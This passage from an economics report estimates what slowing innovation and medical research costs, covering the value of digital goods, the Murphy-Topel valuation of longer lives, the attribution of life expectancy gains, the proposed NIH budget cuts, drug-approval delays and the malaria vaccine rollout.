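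Some people who say they would pay nothing may be objecting to the idea of a charge, and others may ask for more compensation than they need because they resent losing something they already have. Neither willingness to pay nor willingness to accept compensation is clearly the right measure for a ban. Willingness to accept fits a ban on a product people already use, but most research bans stop products that nobody has yet, and willingness to pay may be the better guide for those.

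People ask for large sums to give up Facebook even when real money is at stake, which removes some of the doubt about answers to hypothetical questions. *How much is social media worth?* reports auctions in which Facebook users stated the payment they would need to leave the site, under rules that gave them no reason to exaggerate. The average bid for a year was more than $1,000, although a few very high bids can raise an average much more than a median.

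### Products that users wish did not exist

A person's own valuation of a product can also be a poor guide to whether it does good. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2023) reports experiments with American college students, using real payments. On average, users had to be paid $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual method, both products therefore create a large surplus.

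The researchers then asked what users would pay to have all students at their university, including themselves, leave the platform. On average, TikTok users would pay $28 and Instagram users $10. Many had joined partly because being the only one absent was worse than being there. For products like these, the ordinary experiment gives a positive value when it should be negative, because it counts the pain of being left out as a benefit of the product. The $48 for Facebook may include some of the same effect, since it also measures what one person must be paid to leave while everybody else stays.

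Products can also harm people outside the market. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors mention false news on social media and damage to health that users do not fully recognise. GDP does not capture these harms either, and spending on repairs after accidents or pollution can raise it. An estimate of the value lost when progress slows has to subtract the gain from stopping harmful products.

### Leisure, lifespan and inequality

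Charles Jones and Peter Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, took a broader approach and measured the value of a whole way of life. (This is not the Jones who wrote with Summers.) They imagine someone who will live as a random member of a country's population, without knowing whether rich or poor, or how long. In a simplified form of their measure, the value of that life is

e × (u + log c + v − σ²/2)

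Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ is the spread of log consumption across people. The constant u sets how much a year of life is worth compared with extra consumption. Inequality lowers the total because an extra dollar matters less to the rich. With σ at 0.6, people would give up about 16 per cent of average consumption for perfect equality.

Jones and Klenow ask what share of American consumption would make an American as well off as a person elsewhere. In the mid-2000s, French GDP per head was about 67 per cent of the American level, but French welfare was about 92 per cent, because French people lived longer, worked less and had more equal incomes. Across the countries they followed over time, welfare grew by about 3.1 per cent a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, while income grew by 2.1 per cent. Most of the extra growth came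 from longer lives. Innovation does not account for all of the extra growth, since leisure and inequality also depend on taxes, laws and customs.

### How much larger does the loss become?

In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, Chad Syverson (2017) argues against very large corrections to GDP. Measured US productivity has grown more slowly since 2004, and some economists suspected that statisticians were missing the value of new digital goods. Syverson calculated that, to explain the slowdown, they would have to be missing at least $2.7 trillion of output a year by 2015. The largest estimate he could find of the surplus from digital goods was less than a third of that. Productivity growth also slowed in dozens of other countries, and it slowed no more in those that used or made more digital technology.

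However, Syverson's argument is about whether the error changed, not how large it is. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth every year before and after 2004, true growth would have slowed as much as measured growth. Large gains could therefore be missing from GDP in both periods. The hypothetical value of search engines alone would exceed his $2.7 trillion, but search engines and email were already common before the slowdown began.

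A third of $2.7 trillion is about 5 per cent of American GDP in 2015, close to the upper limit from the ranking exercise. If all of it had appeared since 2004, it would add about 0.45 points to yearly growth. Jones and Summers's corrections for overstated inflation add 0.65 or 1.1 points. Applying any one of these corrections raises the estimated permanent loss from a one-year pause in innovation by between a quarter and three-fifths, from the equivalent of 1.8 per cent of income to about 2.3 to 2.9 per cent, before counting longer life. An analyst should not add the corrections together, because they overlap. New goods are one reason official inflation is too high.

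The correction for a ban on a single technology could be almost any size. The surplus from generative AI is about twelve times what consumers pay for it, while the TikTok experiments suggest that some successful products leave their users worse off.

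## What have past gains in health and lifespan been worth?

In 1900, nearly 18 per cent of American boys died before their first birthday. At the death rates of 2000, the same share of males would not have died until age 62. Life expectancy at birth rose by about thirty years over the century. GDP includes what Americans paid for doctors and drugs, but not the value of the extra years.

Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated what the added years of life were worth to the people who gained them. They started from the value of a statistical life, which they set at an average of $6.3 million for people between 25 and 55. That figure came from studies of the extra pay workers want for riskier jobs, and EPA had used it since 1999.

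### The value of one more year

Murphy and Topel treat that sum as the total value of all the years a person has left. Let v(t) be the value of living through the year at age t, S(t) the chance of surviving to it, and r the interest rate. In yearly steps, the value of remaining life at age a is the sum, over all later ages, of

v(t) × S(t) ÷ (1 + r)^(t − a)

The value of a single year is

v = y + c × Φ

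Here y is full income and c is full consumption, which both include free time valued at the person's wage. Φ is the consumer surplus per dollar of consumption. A year of life is therefore worth more than a year's pay, and this matters most for retired people, who have no wages but a lot of free time.

For example, a man of 50 might earn $30 an hour, including benefits, for 2,000 hours a year, and have another 2,000 hours free. He saves nothing, and his full income, which counts his free hours at the same rate, is $120,000. Φ depends on how far his consumption would have to fall before he would be no better off alive than dead. Murphy and Topel assume it would have to fall to a tenth of its present level, though they know of no formal evidence on this. With logarithmic utility, Φ is then ln(10) − 1, or about 1.30, and a year of his life is worth $120,000 × 2.30 = $276,000.

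Murphy and Topel prefer to assume that people are less willing to shift spending between years than logarithmic utility implies, so extra spending in other years does less to make up for a lost year. This raises Φ to 2.11 and makes the year worth $373,000. The other assumptions they consider give values between $169,000 and $731,000.

A year of life is worth most at around age 50, after decades of rising wages. People then spend less as their health declines, and by 80 a year is worth less than half as much. The value of all remaining life peaks earlier because younger people have more years left. It is about $7 million near age 30, $5 million at 50 and $2 million at 70. When income rises by 10 per cent, the value of a year rises by more than 13 per cent.

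A fall in death rates raises S(t), the chance of being alive at later ages. Suppose a treatment raises the 50-year-old's chance of living through the year at 80 by ten percentage points. If that year is worth $170,000 and the interest rate is 3.5 per cent, the gain is 0.10 × $170,000 ÷ 1.035³⁰, or about $6,000 today. The treatment's value to him is the sum of the gains at every later age. Murphy and Topel did this calculation for the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 and found that men of 50 had gained five years of life expectancy, worth $460,000. Their national totals add up everybody's gains, including those of people not yet born.

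### Gains since 1900

By this method, the longevity gains of the twentieth century were worth over $1.2 million to the representative American in 2000. A newborn gained nearly $2 million and a man between 20 and 40 about $1 million. More than half of the newborn's gain had occurred by 1930 and more than 80 per cent by 1950, mainly because fewer infants and children died.

These sums include the value of longer lives from all causes, including medical research, cleaner water, better food and less smoking. They cannot be used directly as the loss from stopping research, because much of the gain might have come without it.

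Murphy and Topel offer a way to check whether the figures are reasonable. A man of 30 in 2000 could expect to live 11.3 years longer than a man of 30 in 1900, and their estimate implies that he would be roughly indifferent between keeping those years and giving them up for $1 million. In Chicago Booth's *The Value of Life*, Topel describes a similar offer of $1.2 million for thirty years. That makes the estimate look more cautious than it is, because thirty years is the gain for a newborn. The gain at 30 is smaller because anyone who had reached that age in 1900 had already survived the dangerous years of childhood.

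Murphy and Topel also value each decade's gains using incomes from that decade, and count the gains as part of what the country produced. The table gives yearly averages per person for some decades, in 2004 dollars.

| Decade | GDP | Value of longer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1900–1910 | $6,011 | $4,987 |
| 1910–1920 | $7,239 | $2,754 |
| 1940–1950 | $13,592 | $12,314 |
| 1960–1970 | $20,343 | $2,381 |
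| 1970–1980 | $25,342 | $12,839 |
| 1990–2000 | $32,057 | $8,240 |

The influenza pandemic explains the low figure for the 1910s in this table. Income grew quickly in the 1960s while health barely improved, and the reverse happened in the 1970s. NBER's research summary *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2005) reports that counting these health gains would raise output per person by 10 to 50 per cent. Those percentages match health's share of the combined total, but the increase over GDP alone ranges from 12 per cent in the 1960s to 91 per cent in the 1940s.

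### Gains since 1970, and what health care cost

Murphy and Topel value the fall in death rates between 1970 and 2000 at $95 trillion. That is about $3.2 trillion a year, or half of average annual GDP over the period. About two-thirds of this value went to people alive in 2000, and later generations will receive the rest. In the working-paper version, *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2005), they attribute about $1.5 trillion a year, nearly half the total, to lower mortality from heart disease.

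The comparison with GDP somewhat overstates the gains, because it values thirty years of them at the incomes and population of 2000 but uses GDP from the whole period. If each decade's gains are valued at that decade's incomes, as in the table, they average about a third of GDP per person.

Americans also spent much more on health care, which rose from 11.3 per cent of consumption in 1970 to 19.6 per cent in 2000. Murphy and Topel put the present value of the extra spending at about $35 trillion, which leaves a net gain of $61 trillion. Nearly two-thirds of the net gain came in the 1970s. In the 1990s, spending on women and girls in every age group except newborns rose by more than their longer lives were worth.

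This subtraction only roughly measures what the gains cost, because some of the spending relieved pain or disability without prolonging life, and some of the gains came from causes outside medicine, such as cleaner air. People may also give up something they enjoy to become healthier. Murphy and Topel estimate that if middle-aged men had lived longer only because they learned that smoking was dangerous and smoked less, their net gain, after subtracting the lost pleasure, would be about half of the gross gain.

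The $95 trillion leaves out the value of better health during life, which Murphy and Topel estimate roughly. A man of 55 in 2000 had the same death rate as a man of 49 in 1970, so they assume he was also six years younger in other respects. On this assumption, better health was worth up to $1 million to men in their late forties, about twice the largest gain from longer life. But people can live longer without feeling younger, so this figure is much less reliable than the others.

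### Longer lives compared with higher incomes

Nordhaus asked whether people would rather have the gains in health since 1950 or the gains in living standards. Murphy and Topel report that he estimated in *The Health of Nations* (2003) that the two were worth about the same. If a slowdown in research held back both equally, an estimate of lost income alone would miss about half of the loss.

Murphy and Topel's results are broadly consistent with this. In their estimates, one year's gain in longevity after 1970 was worth between a third and a half of a year's GDP, depending on which incomes are used to value it. Under Jones and Summers's formula, one year of income growth at 1.8 per cent is worth 36 per cent of a year's income at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and 51 per cent at 3.5 per cent. But in Jones and Klenow's welfare measure, longer life added less than half as much to yearly growth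 as income did.

### Health accounts

National totals cannot show which kinds of health care were worth their cost. To find out, Cutler, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States*, built a supplement to the national accounts that treats each disease as an industry whose product is better health. They used surveys of about 10,000 older Americans a year to measure spending, deaths and quality of life for 80 conditions between 1999 and 2012.

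In a presentation with the same title, Cutler (2022) starts with a simple comparison of health gains and medical spending. Quality-adjusted life expectancy at 65, which counts a person's expected remaining years in QALYs, rose by about one year, which he values at $100,000. Medical spending per person rose by $4,800 a year, or about $85,000 over the rest of a lifetime, leaving a net gain of about $15,000.

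However, older Americans had more illnesses in 2012 than in 1999, partly because of obesity. To allow for this, NBER's *The Benefits of Recent Medical Treatment Changes Have Outweighed Their Costs* (2021) estimates that quality-adjusted life expectancy would have risen by 1.7 years, worth $170,000, if illness had not become more common. Changes in treatment accounted for 60 per cent of the extra spending, or about $58,000 over a lifetime. The net gain from treatment was therefore about $113,000 per person, calculated from unrounded figures. On these figures, the new treatments were worth their cost if a year in good health is worth more than about $34,000.

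The correction also shows that medicine can contribute more than the net gain in healthy life. Here treatment added 1.7 years, but more widespread illness took away 0.7.

Treatment of heart and circulatory disease did best, adding nearly a year of healthy life for patients with these conditions while the present value of their lifetime costs rose by only $5,157. Care for back pain, arthritis and similar conditions became more expensive without improving patients' health, which the researchers attribute partly to opioids. Across all conditions, they estimate that medical productivity grew by 1.5 per cent a year, whereas conventional statistics suggest that it fell.

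These results depend on assigning each patient's costs and disabilities to particular diseases, which is hard when many older people have several. The researchers also assume that treating one disease does not change how many people get another, apart from risk factors they identified in advance. The figures in Cutler (2025), in *The Value of Medical Spending in Rich Countries*, still cover only Americans aged 65 and over and compare 1999 with 2012.

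Cutler's data also raise doubts about Murphy and Topel's rough estimate for health during life. Death rates among older Americans fell between 1999 and 2012, but their average quality-of-life score hardly changed. This suggests that quality of life need not improve along with survival, though it does not refute the estimate, which covers a different period and age group.

### From small risks to whole lives

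A worker who accepts an extra $500 a year for a 1 in 10,000 higher risk of death has made a choice about a very small danger. Using that choice to value eleven years of life is a large extrapolation. Willingness to pay and willingness to accept should be close for a small change in risk, but they can differ greatly for a large one, even if people are consistent.

The logarithmic version of the model shows how much the amount a man would pay to keep extra years of life can differ from the amount he would need to be paid to give them up. Assume no discounting, and that a man of 30 has 46.2 years left, compared with 34.9 in 1900. To keep the additional 11.3 years, he would give up at most 43 per cent of his consumption every year, or about 20 years of full income in total. To accept the shorter life, he would need his consumption to more than double, and the increase would total about 39 years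 of full income. Multiplying the 11.3 years by the value of each, as Murphy and Topel do, gives 26 years of full income.

Murphy and Topel answer such doubts with the offer of $1 million, which readers can judge without any theory about small risks. A defender could add that the problem is less serious for most slowdowns in research. A ban that delays one treatment by three years changes most people's chance of dying by a small amount, which is the kind of change the wage studies measure. The objection is stronger against the totals for a whole century.

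The wage studies also mostly cover healthy, working-age people at risk of a fatal accident, whereas most of the recent gains went to older people at risk of heart disease. Murphy and Topel quote EPA's scientific advisers, who found no published studies showing that people with disabilities or chronic illness would pay less to live longer. In the model, too, a lifelong disability does not lower the value of a person's life.

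### Rich and poor

A method based on willingness to pay gives lower values to the lives of poorer people. Suppose a second man of 50 has a quarter of the first man's full income and needs the same minimum level of consumption for life to be worth living. In the logarithmic version, a year of his life is worth $30,000 × ln(2.5), or about $27,500, which is about a tenth of the $276,000 for the first man.

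Economists who defend the method reply that it describes the trade-offs people would make for themselves. A poor family may reasonably prefer food or schooling to a small cut in risk, and a government that spent the family's money as if the family were rich would make it worse off. This is a good reply when the same people pay and benefit, but it is much weaker when a ban in a rich country delays a vaccine for a poor one, because the people waiting for the vaccine are not choosing to spend the money on something else.

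An extra dollar matters more to a poorer person, and analysts can adjust for this. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar matters four times as much to the second man, which raises the value of his year from a tenth to two-fifths of the first man's. The remaining gap comes from the assumption that life close to the minimum is barely worth living. Analysts can avoid the gap altogether by counting QALYs or applying one value to everybody. Murphy and Topel in effect do the latter within the United States, giving everyone of the same age the same value for a year of life.

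### Different values of a statistical life

Estimates of the value of a statistical life also vary widely. Murphy and Topel cite one survey with a reasonable range of $4 million to $9 million, and a later one with a range of $5.5 million to $7.5 million. They note that readers who prefer another value can scale the results. At $4 million, the gains since 1970 fall from $95 trillion to about $61 trillion, and at $9 million they rise to about $136 trillion. The gains exceed the growth in health spending as long as a statistical life is worth more than about $2.3 million.

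Some researchers have used much lower values. In a 1997 study, Cutler and Elizabeth Richardson valued a year of life at $25,000. At that value, the gains since 1970 would be worth much less than the extra spending. Murphy and Topel object that $25,000 is less than a typical worker earns in a year, even before counting the value of free time.

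## How many lives depend on the pace of medical research?

Americans would have lost only part of Murphy and Topel's $95 trillion if medical research had been slower. To estimate that part, researchers first have to work out how much medicine, public health, income and education each contributed to longer lives.

### Credit for longer lives

The British physician Thomas McKeown thought that medicine deserved little credit for the increase in life expectancy. Deaths from tuberculosis fell by 80 per cent before doctors had an effective treatment, and other infections followed the same pattern. McKeown saw little effect from public health before 1900 either, so he concluded that people were living longer because they ate better. *The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) reports that many experts found this argument unconvincing. English aristocrats, for example,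 presumably ate better than other people from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century but lived no longer.

Higher income alone explains little of the later gain in life expectancy. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated that it accounts for about 15 per cent of the rise between the 1930s and the 1960s. In 2000 China had the income level of the United States in the 1880s, but its life expectancy was about 72 years, roughly the same as that of the United States in 1970.

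Clean water did much more: by one estimate, it accounted for half of the fall in American mortality in the first third of the twentieth century. Vaccines contributed surprisingly little in rich countries, because few people there were still dying of most of the diseases when the vaccines arrived. Treatment became important later. Americans gained seven years of life expectancy between 1960 and 2000, and 70 per cent of that gain came from falling deaths from heart and circulatory disease. Cutler attributes up to two-thirds of the fall in those deaths to medical advances. On those figures, better treatment of these diseases added as much as 3.3 years.

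Public health also depends on research. Cities built most of their water and sewage systems after scientists accepted the germ theory of disease in the 1880s and 1890s, and American smoking rates halved after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on the dangers of smoking. Cutler and colleagues tentatively conclude that scientific and technical advance ultimately determines health, though higher incomes cause some of that advance and education helps people use it.

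In *Contributions Of Public Health, Pharmaceuticals, And Other Medical Care To US Life Expectancy Changes*, Buxbaum, Chernew and colleagues (2020) broke down in more detail the 3.3-year rise in American life expectancy from 1990 to 2015. They started with 1990 death rates and changed one cause of death at a time to its 2015 rate to see how much life expectancy moved. They then used published models, surveys and their own judgement to explain each change. The table shows some of the largest changes.

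| Cause of death | Years gained | Public health | Drugs | Other medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 1.76 | 39% | 52% | 7% |
| Lung cancer | 0.34 | 81% | 5% | 11% |
| Stroke | 0.33 | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.24 | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| Motor vehicle accidents | 0.19 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Accidental poisoning and overdose | −0.32 | 4% | 96% | 0% |

Across the twelve causes of death studied, public health accounts for 44 per cent of the 3.3-year gain in life expectancy, drugs for 35 per cent and other medical care for 13 per cent. Smaller causes of death make up most of the rest, and an unexplained rise in recorded deaths from dementia offset some of the gain.

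Some of these shares rest on thin evidence. The division for HIV comes mainly from a survey of sixteen physicians. The timing supports their view, since deaths fell steeply in 1996 and 1997, when combination therapy became widely available. Buxbaum and colleagues also count deaths from heroin and fentanyl against pharmaceuticals, because many users had started on prescription opioids. If they blamed weak regulation instead, pharmaceuticals would account for 44 per cent of the gain and public health for 35 per cent. All four researchers had grants from the drug industry's trade association.

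The share for drugs also includes gains from older drugs that more people started to take. Statins, for example, which lower cholesterol, came onto the market in the late 1980s and spread widely in the 1990s. Most of the public health gains came from practices already known to help, such as wearing seatbelts and not smoking. So if all medical research had stopped in 1990, Americans would still have gained a good part of the 3.3 years.

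### Technical progress as a leftover

The same problem affects estimates for poorer countries. Jamison, Murphy and Sandbu (2016), in *Why has under-5 mortality decreased at such different rates in different countries?*, attribute around 80 per cent of the recent fall in child deaths to technical progress. They did not count vaccines or drugs to get this figure. In simplified form, their method fits an equation such as

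log(child mortality) = a − b × log(income) − c × education − τ × year

and τ is the yearly fall in mortality that income, education and the other measured factors do not predict. Economists call this leftover technical progress. It includes new vaccines, but also wider use of old ones, better-run clinics and anything else that improved over time and that the equation leaves out. Errors in the income figures can end up there too.

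Jamison and colleagues let τ differ between countries, whereas the usual method assumes it is the same everywhere. Under the usual assumption, doubling a country's income lowers child mortality by about 22 per cent. When τ can vary, the estimate falls to about 8 per cent, probably because some countries that grew richer were also improving health in other ways.

Differences in τ explain most of the variation between countries in how fast child deaths fell. A vaccine discovered in one country is in principle available to all, so a government that lowers child mortality faster than its neighbours has usually made better use of existing knowledge. Much of the 80 per cent must therefore reflect how quickly countries adopted discoveries. Even if the world had stopped making discoveries, that part of the fall could have continued until every country had caught up.

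McKeown also argued for nutrition by elimination, ruling out medicine and public health and crediting food with what remained. Jamison and colleagues measure the effects of income and education and credit technology with the rest. Both methods tend to favour whichever explanation the researcher does not measure.

### The $8 trillion estimate

In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, by about 40 per cent. Cutler and Glaeser (2025), in *Cutting the NIH*, estimated that Americans would lose health worth $8.2 trillion over 25 years. Their calculation needs seven assumptions:

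1. The NIH could make some savings through efficiency, so the cut would do as much damage as an effective cut of 33 per cent.
2. A 33 per cent cut would lead to 15.3 per cent fewer patents linked to new drugs. This comes from an earlier study by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues, who used quirks in NIH funding rules that gave some research areas more money than others.
3. With 15.3 per cent fewer patents, there would be 15.3 per cent fewer new therapies.
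4. New therapies produced 48 per cent of the 3.3 years that Americans gained between 1990 and 2015.
5. With full funding, therapies would add as much again over the next 25 years, and the missing ones would have been as useful as the average.
6. All 340 million Americans would lose the same amount of life.
7. A year of life is worth $100,000, which is at the low end of the usual range.

The loss per person is then 0.153 × 0.48 × 3.3 = 0.24 years, or nearly three months. Across the whole population, that is 82 million years of life, worth $8.2 trillion. The government would save $20 billion a year, or $500 billion over the period, so the loss is about sixteen times the saving.

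The fourth assumption is probably the weakest. The 48 per cent is the sum of Buxbaum and colleagues' shares for drugs and other medical care. Those shares include older treatments, cancer screening and surgery, but a cut to the NIH would not take away, for example, statins that doctors already prescribe.

The fifth assumption leaves out how long research takes to produce drugs. In *How Changes to Funding for the NIH and Changes in the FDA's Review Times* (2025), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the effects of proposed laws, examined a permanent 10 per cent cut to NIH funding. The CBO expects about 44 new drugs a year without the cut. With it, there would be 1 fewer drug in the first decade, 9 fewer in the second and 20 fewer in the third, when the loss would reach its full 4.5 per cent. The number of drugs ready for human trials would take twelve years to fall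 by its full amount, and a drug then needs about seven years to get through trials and approval.

CBO and Cutler and Glaeser both estimate that each 1 per cent cut in funding eventually removes about 0.45 per cent of new drugs. Their agreement is weak confirmation because CBO also relies partly on the study by Azoulay and colleagues. The two estimates differ on timing. In CBO's figures, about 20 of the 1,100 drugs expected in the first 25 years would be missing, which is 1.8 per cent, or two-fifths of the full effect. If the same delay applied to the larger cut, Cutler and Glaeser's estimated loss would fall to about 33 million years of life, worth $3.3 trillion. If half of the 48 per cent also came from wider use of older treatments, the loss would fall to about $1.6 trillion.

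Even that loss is more than three times the saving. The two would be equal only if the loss fell to 5 million years of life. The 25-year window also favours the cut, because it includes all the money saved but excludes drugs that would have appeared later. The estimate also excludes patients in other countries, who would lose the same drugs.

These revised figures are rough. CBO did not estimate the effect of a 35 to 38 per cent cut because it had not yet assessed whether evidence from past funding changes can predict the effects of cuts that large. Its own estimate covers only NIH grants for research before human trials. It leaves out NIH-funded trials, where a cut would reduce the number of new drugs sooner. CBO's model also does not estimate how much good each drug does.

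### Drugs linked to grants at risk

Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat asked which past grants a smaller NIH would not have made. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used reviewers' scores to find the lowest-ranked 40 per cent of grants made between 1980 and 2007. They then checked whether drugs approved in this century were linked to those grants.

How many drugs depended on them varies with the test. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* gives the results for 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, all of them small-molecule drugs, which are chemically simpler than vaccines or antibodies:

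| Link to an at-risk grant | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A patent directly acknowledges the grant | 14 | 2.5% |
| At least a quarter of the research cited in patents came from such grants | 65 | 11.7% |
| A patent cites at least one study from such a grant | 286 | 51.4% |

Cutler and Glaeser's 15.3 per cent is a little above the middle figure. But a citation does not show that the drug needed the research. Inventors may cite a paper as background, or another funder might have paid for the work. Even when the research is directly acknowledged, another laboratory might have reached the same result a year later.

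The true effect could also be larger than these links suggest. The researchers did not trace cases where NIH work led to a second study that led to a drug, and they left out biological drugs and scientists who would have abandoned their careers for lack of money. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech in *'Alternative history' of the NIH shows how a 40% budget cut may thwart new medicines* that people should take the analysis seriously "even if they don't take it literally".

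The drugs linked to low-ranked grants were no less valuable than the others, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*. This supports Jones and Summers's doubt that funders can tell in advance which projects are safe to cut.

### What Congress did

Congress rejected the cut. The administration had asked for $28.4 billion for 2026, but the final budget was $47.2 billion, according to Harvard's *Congress Moves to Finalize FY26 Appropriations* (2026). The president signed the law on 3 February 2026, and *President Signs Bill to Fund NIH for FY 2026* (Kuo, 2026) puts the increase over the previous year at $415 million. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released a bill on 16 November that would give the NIH $49 billion, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects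 in Federal Spending Bill*.

The money has reached scientists late, though. The NIH committed its 2025 grants about 44 days behind the average pace of the previous four years, and was 42 days behind in early July 2026, as WXXI News reports in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved* (2026). Officials added another level of political review, and the agency lost staff who process grants. In 2025, 3.9 per cent of yearly renewals came at least 90 days late, compared with 0.7 per cent before. Universities often lend researchers money for up to 90 days. After that, some laboratories have lost staff and experiments, and these losses can be permanent.

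### Waiting for approval

Regulators can also delay a finished drug. In 1962 the United States began requiring companies to prove that a new drug was effective, in addition to proving that it was safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs each year then fell by more than half, and argued that patients lost far more by going without new drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Others pointed to a "drug lag", because many drugs reached patients in Britain years before they reached patients in the United States. But new drugs became rarer in Britain too, so the American law probably explains only part of the fall.

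Slow review had already prevented a disaster in the United States. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, and few American babies were affected. West Germany, with less than a third of the American population, had several thousand cases. The drug lag also sometimes protected Americans. British doctors prescribed the heart drug practolol from 1970, but its maker withdrew it from general use a few years later because it damaged some patients' eyes.

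The best comparison of the two kinds of harm comes from a period when American drug review became faster. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they estimated that 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. By these estimates, the net gain was at least 84,000 years of life.

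This comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with new warnings. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to cause safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. If Carpenter's team is right, some of the harm came from decisions rushed to meet deadlines, and having more reviewers could prevent it without slowing approval.

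### The malaria vaccine

The delay to RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, probably led to the loss of many more years of life. In a large trial in African children that ended in 2014, four doses prevented about a third of malaria cases over four years. The European regulator gave a favourable opinion in July 2015. But the trial had also recorded more meningitis among vaccinated children, and more deaths among vaccinated girls than among other girls, so the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for pilot programmes before it would recommend wide use. These began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019. WHO recommended the vaccine in October 2021, and the first routine programme outside the pilot countries started in January 2024.

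The manufacturer, GSK, had said it could supply up to 15 million doses a year, enough for 3.75 million children. Melissa Penny and colleagues (2016) compared four models of malaria and predicted that, in places where the disease is common, the vaccine would prevent 484 deaths for every 100,000 children who received all four doses. At that rate, each year of delay led to about 18,000 preventable deaths, with a range of about 7,000 to 32,000 across the models. If each child would have lived another sixty years, 18,000 deaths amount to about a million lost years of life, several times as many as Philipson and colleagues estimate Americans gained from faster drug review.

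The real loss was smaller to the extent that countries would have started slowly, children would have missed doses or donors would have refused to pay. The delay also had some value, because it gave the pilots time to check whether the vaccine was killing girls. If it had been, a quick launch would have been a catastrophe and might have turned parents against other vaccines. The pilots found no such danger, and deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13 per cent among eligible children in the areas that offered the vaccine.

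But nearly four years passed between the European opinion and the first vaccinations in the pilots. Organisers spent most of that time raising money and preparing, which produced no information about safety. Starting the pilots in 2016 would have protected children from the same risk and provided the answer about three years sooner.

### Early and late delays

CBO's letter also lets readers compare a delay at the end of drug development with a cut at the beginning. If the FDA took nine months longer to review each drug, about 33 of the 44 drugs expected in the first year would be approved in the second year instead. Annual approvals would then return nearly to normal, but every drug would still arrive nine months late, so patients would always be about 33 drugs behind. Longer review would also make drugs more expensive to develop, so companies would abandon 3 drugs in the first decade and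 10 in each later decade.

Adding these losses together gives the number of drugs that patients would lack at different times:

| Years after the change | 10% cut to the NIH | Nine months' longer review |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 36 |
| 20 | 10 | 46 |
| 30 | 30 | 56 |
| 60 | 90 | 86 |

The NIH cut eventually does more damage than the longer review, but only after more than fifty years, by which time most of today's adults will have died.

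The same holds for a single month. Suppose the treatment from the earlier example, which would save 100,000 lives a year, is ready for approval. A month's delay would mean about 8,300 more deaths among people who are already ill, and nobody could make up the lost month later. If the treatment is instead still a laboratory idea, twenty years from use and with a 1 in 20 chance of success, a month's delay would mean about 420 more deaths on average, many of them among people who are healthy today or not yet born. That delay might also never reach patients, because the researchers have twenty years to make up the month and a rival may develop the treatment first.

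Basic research can still matter as much in total, because one discovery may lead to many treatments. If the laboratory's idea could lead to twenty such treatments, each with the same chance of success, a month's delay that was never made up would again mean about 8,300 lives lost. The delay would make almost no difference to an 80-year-old with heart disease but might greatly affect a child born today.

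## What would slower ageing or a cure for a major disease be worth?

A slowdown in research today would mostly delay treatments that do not exist yet. Murphy and Topel applied their value of a year of life to such treatments and estimated that a permanent 1 per cent fall in American deaths from cancer would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans. A complete cure would be worth about $50 trillion. They also compared different causes of death:

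| Cause of death | Value of a 10% fall in the death rate |
|---|---|
| All causes | $18.5 trillion |
| Heart and circulatory disease | $5.7 trillion |
| Cancer | $4.7 trillion |
| Accidents | $1.4 trillion |
| Infections other than pneumonia and influenza | $0.6 trillion |
| Diabetes | $0.5 trillion |

Progress against a disease is worth most to people slightly younger than the age when people usually get it, because they will benefit soon. The value of research on cancer and heart disease therefore rose as the large generation born after the Second World War approached old age.

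Murphy and Topel value a 1 per cent cut in cancer deaths at $500 billion. They use this figure to judge a hypothetical "war on cancer" that spends an extra $100 billion on research and treatment. They consider it worthwhile if it has a one-in-five chance of cutting cancer deaths by 1 per cent and otherwise achieves nothing. The expected benefit is then 0.2 × $500 billion, or $100 billion, which only just covers the cost. A 1 per cent chance of a complete cure would have an expected benefit five times as large.

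The $500 billion does not allow for the future cost of treating patients. If treatment absorbed 36 per cent of the gain, as extra health spending did between 1970 and 2000, the $100 billion programme would need a 31 per cent chance of success to break even. The estimate also leaves out benefits to patients in other countries and any improvement in health during life, which would raise it.

### Competing risks

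Someone cured of cancer may die of a stroke a few years later. Because of such competing risks, as demographers call them, a cure adds fewer years to life expectancy than people tend to think.

The effect is easy to calculate because adult death rates rise roughly exponentially with age. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, use this curve for the yearly death rate at age a, which they fitted to an American life expectancy of 78.9 years:

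0.3319 × e^(0.0966 × (a − 97.6))

Suppose one disease causes a quarter of deaths at every age, and a cure prevents all of them. The death rate at each age falls by a quarter. On this curve, people then have the death rate that people 3.0 years younger have now (ln(4/3)/0.0966 = 3.0), so life expectancy rises by about three years. Only a quarter of people benefit, and they gain about twelve years each on average. The gain is small because the disease mostly kills old people, who have few years left. In the same model, the average person has 21.7 years left at 60 and 8.4 at 80.

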